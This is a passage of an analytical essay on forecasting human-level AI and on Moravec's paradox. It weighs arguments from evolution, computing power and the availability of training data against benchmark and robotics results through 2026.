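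For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests a scale with evolution at one end and a single brain at the other. The less engineers know, the closer they are to needing evolution's brute-force search. He thinks gradient descent moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude away from the evolution end, and that further discoveries will move it closer to the computation one brain performs, or below it. He expects a good enough design could use less computation than a brain does. One reason is that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A fast processor can work through many parallel steps one after another, but slow parallel units can't always speed up a calculation whose steps depend on one another. He also points out that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. This reason is weaker, because a brain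 can waste energy on each operation without performing unnecessary operations.

Later events have given each side some support. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with being right about how much larger training runs would achieve, but concludes that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Yudkowsky had expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, but he had also suspected that enlarging the GPT design would stop helping much at about the level of GPT-4. Later models have gone well beyond that level, though developers changed their training methods as well as the scale, so this isn't a clean test of his suspicion.

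### The brain's complexity as evidence

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, criticised a common argument for expecting AGI to take a long time. The argument is that the brain has some property engineers can't reproduce, and that because evolution took very long to produce it, engineers will need a long time too. Kokotajlo replied that evolution tends to make things complicated, efficient and hard to understand even when a simple, wasteful design would work. If a plain neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for AGI, our brains would still look exactly as they do now.

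For example, suppose someone thinks a simple design is as likely to work as to fail. Suppose also that brains would certainly be complicated if a simple design would fail, and 99% likely to be complicated if it would work. Finding that brains are complicated would then raise the probability that a simple design would fail from 50% to only 50.3%.

Kokotajlo compared AI with powered flight. Aeroplanes arrived at about the time when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, a pattern he had predicted before he collected the data on engines. This happened even though a nineteenth-century sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, including how they soar without flapping and stay stable in the air. Kokotajlo concluded that human-level AI could similarly become feasible in the years after networks match the brain in size and length of training, though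 he called the flight example weak evidence.

Critics answered with the example of nuclear fusion. Stars show that sustained fusion is possible, but decades of work have not produced a commercial fusion power station. Flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once, so flight may be easier to achieve. The same aerodynamics apply to birds and aeroplanes, so the power of a bird's muscles indicates what an engine needs. Nobody has found a comparable law for how much computation thinking requires. As Yudkowsky's objection implies, this makes matching the brain's computing power a much less reliable milestone than matching a bird's muscle power.

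These replies weaken Kokotajlo's milestone but not his point about complexity, since they don't show that the brain's complexity is evidence against simple designs. He accepted that a property of the brain could be a good reason to expect delay if it is necessary for AGI and engineers are unlikely to work it out soon after they have enough computing power. His example was people's ability to learn from little data, though the argument he sketched from it had not yet convinced him. Language may not require this ability, since developers can train a model on 100,000 times as many words as a child hears. The ability is more likely to be necessary for work in which examples are scarce and every trial is slow or expensive.

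## Which human abilities machines have matched first

The order in which machines have acquired human abilities since the 1950s only partly supports the claim that older abilities are harder to reproduce. Machines mastered arithmetic and chess early and still lack dexterity, which fits the claim. But they learned to recognise objects, a very old ability, years before they could hold a sensible conversation, a much newer one. The amount of recorded data available for training explains more of the order than age does.

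### Moravec's and Brooks's explanations

The Stanford Cart, a camera-equipped robot that Moravec programmed in the 1970s, took about five hours to cross a large room because a mainframe computer spent 15 minutes analysing images before each one-metre move. Yet computers of the time could add a million large numbers in a second, and "expert systems" reasoned about narrow subjects at roughly human speed.

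In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) used an early version of his argument from age to explain the contrast. He wrote that senses and muscle control had been developing for a billion years and common-sense reasoning for about a million, while deep thinking was "little more than a parlor trick" that people had learned in the last few thousand years. A billion years is too long even by his own account, since the same essay says the most complicated animals a billion years ago were something like hydras, without brains or eyes.

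Hans Moravec estimated that the brain uses its neurons very inefficiently for arithmetic. If one hundred-millionth of them were rewired as an adding machine, they could add a thousand numbers a second. A whole brain organised this way would be 100,000 times faster than the computers of 1984. Because of this inefficiency, a small computer can easily beat people at arithmetic. Vision already uses its neurons about as efficiently as the hypothetical adding machine would, so a computer needs something close to the brain's full power to match it.

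Moravec estimated that the brain's visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 basic retinal operations a second, while a good program on a typical computer needed two minutes for one. He concluded that computers were 100,000 times too slow for vision and a million times too slow for everything the brain does. At the thousandfold improvement per decade he assumed, they would match the brain in 20 years. But he converted 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour, when it is 36 million. Correcting this error makes computers 12 million times too slow for the whole brain, which adds less than four years to his forecast.

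A lack of computing power can't fully explain why robots have clumsy hands. Epoch AI estimates that a single H100, a chip used to train AI, has about as much raw processing power as a human brain, yet robots with access to thousands of these chips are still clumsy.

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued from the timeline of life. He noted that vertebrates took a long time to appear, that apes, humans, farming and writing came late, and that expert knowledge is only a few hundred years old. He concluded that language, reason and expertise must be "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

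Moravec thought reasoning was easy in itself, whereas Brooks thought it was easy for a machine that could already sense and act, so he built insect-like robots first. Language models learned to write fluently and program without a body. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks acknowledges that they did so without the grounding in real-world experience that everyone had expected them to need. He could reply that human text already contains the results of much sensing and acting. If so, machines can get those results from the text, and engineers don't have to develop abilities in the order that evolution did.

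### Old abilities under strong selection

In its 2025 essay on Moravec's paradox, Epoch AI accepts part of Moravec's explanation but thinks an ability's age is not enough to make it hard to automate. An ability should be hard to automate if it is old and improving it made a large difference to survival or reproduction. Seeing, hearing and moving meet both conditions. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new to have undergone much selection. The ability must also have had room to improve, because extra time makes no difference once evolution has found the best design.

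The essay gives basic communication as an example of an old ability under weak selection. Being good at it brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it, so evolution did not improve it much before human culture began to develop quickly. Computers now exchange data far faster than people can talk. The example is not very convincing, because people are slow at transmitting data but good at working out what someone means, and computers took much longer to match them at that.

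Epoch AI also proposes estimating past selection for an ability from how much people living today vary in it, since strong selection tends to leave little variation. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. So the wider the gap between typical and outstanding performers with equal training, the sooner machines should match human performance. On this measure, machines should match people first at chess, then at language, then at control of the muscles, which is the order in which they have progressed. People tend to expect the reverse because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo everyone else.

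This measure is flawed because it depends on what one counts. Suppose a research project has ten steps and the quality of each multiplies the value of the result. A mathematician who is 26% better than a colleague at every step will produce about ten times as much value (1.26<sup>10</sup> ≈ 10). A large gap in output can therefore come from modest differences in ability, like those people show in running or throwing.

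### The early forecasts

Epoch AI expected machines to take over four kinds of work relatively early: the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and substantial parts of high-level management. It gave no dates, so only the predicted order can be checked.

The forecast for mathematics has done very well. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contains problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but corrections can't plausibly explain such a large rise.

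FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check. Research also involves choosing a question and judging whether a result is worth having, and the evidence that machines can do this is weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This shows that agents can do competent engineering and still produce unacceptable research, though two cases are too few to estimate how often that happens.

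Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that they wrote over 80% of the code it added to its own products and systems in May 2026. The figure doesn't measure how much the models contributed to deciding what to build. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code was evidently only one of the limits on how much useful software people produced.

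**Art.** Porter and Machery (2024) found that non-expert readers could not reliably tell AI-generated poems from poems by famous poets, and on average rated the AI poems higher. That study came out before Epoch AI's essay, so what the essay forecast had already happened for short poems. Novels are much harder because the writer has to keep the plot and characters consistent over hundreds of pages.

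**Management.** Epoch AI was more cautious here, and expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them. A small experiment in 2025 suggests why. Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers and handled orders, but customers talked it into discounts, it sold some goods below cost, and the shop lost money. Later versions did better, but running a shop with a few dozen customers is still much simpler than running a company.

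The forecasts for mathematics and software were right, but that isn't strong support for the evolutionary reasoning. Language models were already improving quickly at both by early 2025, so someone could have made the same forecasts just by extending those trends.

### Robots and manual work

Epoch AI expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate because it depends on perception and dexterity. That prediction has been correct so far. No robot does the general work of a plumber or a mechanic, and homes have proved especially difficult for robots to work in.

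Brooks (2026) wrote mid-year in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He says the homes in promotional videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways. He also knows of no dependable demonstration of a robot doing any of the main tasks of elderly care, such as helping someone out of bed or with washing. Brooks knows how messy real homes are, because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into them. He also has a commercial reason to be sceptical of humanoids, because he runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids.

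Measured results are scarcer than videos:

- In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots controlled by AI attempted 50 household tasks in a simulated home. The winning entry, by Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks.
- The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that its robots could wash a greasy pan, turn a key in a lock and make a peanut butter sandwich. Averaged over the tasks it tried, they succeeded about half the time.
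- Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a surgical robot to clip and cut the duct and artery of a gallbladder. It completed the procedure on all eight pig gallbladders they tried, without human help, though these were outside the animal and did not bleed or move with its breathing.

Brooks blames the slow progress on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see her hand and feel the forces in her muscles.

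Robot developers mostly work without this information. One common method is to have a person steer a robot through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds, repeat it hundreds of times, and train a neural network to copy the movements. The operator feels little or none of what the robot touches, and Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson estimates that the movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel. In 2025 the robot makers Figure and Tesla announced that they would train humanoids on video of people at work, which contains no record of touch or force.

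Holson proposed household tasks for a humanoid competition, and Brooks cited them as examples of what robots couldn't do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence chose its tasks from that list. Its robots used simple two-fingered grippers with no sense of touch, so cameras and enough practice can apparently replace touch in some jobs that seemed to need it. The robots did not manage to hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, which is also on the list. A robot that succeeds only half the time is also useless in most homes.

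Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, forecasts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. The laboratory results above don't contradict this, because he is predicting what robots will do reliably in use. But his forecast depends on nobody finding a good way to record touch, and a decade is a long time for that to hold. His own article describes a promising attempt at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what it touches.

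### Age or data?

Epoch AI's essay forecasts early automation where evolutionary selection was weak and where AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. These conditions often occur together, so separating their effects requires looking at abilities that are evolutionarily old but have plenty of training data, or recent but have little.

| | Plenty of recorded data | Little recorded data |
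|---|---|---|
| **Old abilities** | Recognising objects and speech: matched on standard tests in the 2010s | Dexterity and housework: far from matched |
| **Recent abilities** | Coding: matched on many tasks by 2026 | Management and research judgement: partly matched; unfamiliar abstract games: rapid progress in 2026 |

Dexterity and coding fit either explanation. Hands evolved long ago and nobody has recorded much touch data, so the age of the ability and the amount of data both predict slow progress. Programming is less than a century old and the internet contains an enormous amount of code, so both predict fast progress. Code has the further advantage that running it shows immediately whether it works.

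Object recognition fits the data explanation much better. Animals have recognised food and predators by sight for around 500 million years, and few abilities matter more for survival. If age decided the order, machines should have learned to recognise objects after they learned to write essays. Instead, they improved suddenly in 2012, when AlexNet cut the error rate on a standard test to about 15%, against 26% for the next best entry. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which existed because people had put their pictures online.

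Speech recognition followed a few years later, when Microsoft researchers reported in 2016 that their system transcribed telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers. This example is less clear because speech evolved much later than hearing, which is ancient.

Supporters of the age explanation can point out that engineers borrowed from evolution. As Brooks explains, networks like AlexNet apply the same feature detectors at every position in an image. This arrangement goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima, who based it on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Speech systems similarly start from sound that engineers have cut into short frames and split by frequency. These methods came from work on telephone networks, where engineers had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Brooks thinks engineers have no such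 groundwork for touch, because people have never developed technology to capture, store or transmit it.

The lack of recordings is a good reason to expect dexterity to take longer than vision, but it reflects the limits of recording technology rather than the evolutionary age of the skill. The delay could therefore end fairly quickly if someone found a way to record dexterous movement. The surgical robot supports this, because surgeons operate such machines through controls that register every movement, which gave its developers precise recordings of a skill that would otherwise leave none.

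Vision also shows how hard it is to separate missing ideas from missing computing power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* questioned whether the ideas of 1976 were enough for vision, as well as for intelligence in general. In the 1980s, researchers worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They couldn't put those ideas to full use until they had large collections of images and someone ran the networks on graphics chips. So the commentator was probably right about 1976. Moravec was right that vision needed much more computing power, although in 1984 he expected robots to see and move fairly well within ten years.

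Driving relies on the same evolutionarily old visual abilities, and cars can record as much of it as their owners like. Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. But a system can drive well nearly all the time and still depend on people in unusual situations. Waymo's staff help its cars remotely, for example by telling them to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals. They sent so many requests for confirmation that staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

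Evolutionarily recent abilities with little training data also help test whether an ability's age determines how easy it is to automate. Evolution prepared nobody for management or programming, so if age were what mattered, the two should be about equally easy to automate. The limited evidence so far suggests that progress on management has been much slower. Data on management is scarce because the results of decisions take months or years to appear, nobody can rerun a decision with a different choice, and companies keep the details private. The same problems apply, to a lesser degree, to judging which research question to pursue.

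Using a computer with a mouse and keyboard is a recent human ability, and AI developers started with little data on it. Billions of people do it, but hardly anybody records what they click and why. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues released the benchmark *OSWorld* in 2024, people completed about 72% of its tasks and the best AI system about 12%. Anthropic reported about 66% for a model it released in November 2025, and later models have probably passed the human figure. Developers made up for the missing recordings by building practice environments in which a program can check whether the AI has completed the task.

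ARC-AGI-3 was meant to make such preparation useless. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by exploring. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve every game and that the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the games. It scored 99.9% with other software that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory.

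This rapid progress is hard to classify. Abstract computer games are recent, but rats also explore unfamiliar places and learn what they can do there, so the underlying ability may be very old. Training data may also be less scarce than it looks, because a computer can generate and score thousands of practice games. Even so, a high score does not establish that a model learns as a person does. A person works out the rules in one sitting without special practice, but the score doesn't measure how much the model's training prepared it. Sutskever cares about how much practice each learner needs, and comparing that would require controlling for the model's earlier training.

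On this evidence, the availability of data and quick feedback is a better predictor of machine success than how long ago an ability evolved. But the sample is tiny, and whoever fills in the table chooses the examples, which could bias the result.

### Doubts about the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox comes from researchers' choice of tasks. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has taken a fair sample of tasks and compared how difficult each is for people and for machines. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, because they are boring, and spend little time on tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ.

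Suppose that of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are hard only for people and 25 are hard only for machines. Difficulty for people then has no relation to difficulty for machines. If we leave out the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both because they seem uninteresting, that selection alone creates a perfect paradox, in which every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

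*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* similarly concludes that tasks people find easy are not consistently easy or hard for machines, so programmers can infer very little from how easy people find a task. Epoch AI disagrees because it thinks brains and artificial networks work in fundamentally similar ways. In its view, human and machine difficulty would match if natural selection had not improved some human abilities so much more than others.

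Narayanan's objection refutes the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is weaker against the evolutionary explanation, which only concerns things that brains do well. People are bad at predicting hit songs, so they have no refined evolved design for an engineer to match, and the failure of machines at the same task is irrelevant. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines are a more serious problem for the explanation. Judging how bright a scene is must be among the oldest things that eyes do, yet a few lines of code can do it, so an old ability can evidently be simple.

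He also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that is easy for machines. The reasoning programs Moravec praised were systems like STRIPS, which planned the actions of a robot called Shakey around 1970. STRIPS could work out that Shakey should push a ramp against a platform, drive up the ramp and knock a block off. But Shakey's rooms had clean walls and a few large, smooth objects, and its vision program needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp. Such programs succeeded where people could write down all the rules, as in chess, and failed elsewhere because they lacked common sense.

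Language models have since acquired much common sense from text, so this obstacle is smaller than it was. Narayanan's other suggestion fits the record better. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but nobody can give immediate, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. The results of 2026 mostly fit this pattern. Machines have advanced furthest in mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and have done less well at research that other scientists have to judge. Narayanan wrote that reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and science was still "very much unsolved". The newer mathematics scores don't refute him, because those problems have known answers.

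People used computer vision as a standard example of what AI couldn't do until deep learning succeeded at it. He warns that robots could similarly surprise anyone who now relies on the paradox for reassurance that manual jobs are safe.

Brooks expects no such surprise, and he doubts that current methods will lead to human-level AI at all. *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible, and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Aeroplanes changed the world, but no amount of improvement would have taken one to the Moon, because that needed rockets. Brooks wrote this around 2020, before language models could do most of what they do now, and he has since acknowledged that he did not foresee them. He also admitted that he held the belief before he found the analogy, so the analogy explains his view clearly but gives no independent reason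 to think that human-level intelligence is so far beyond deep learning.
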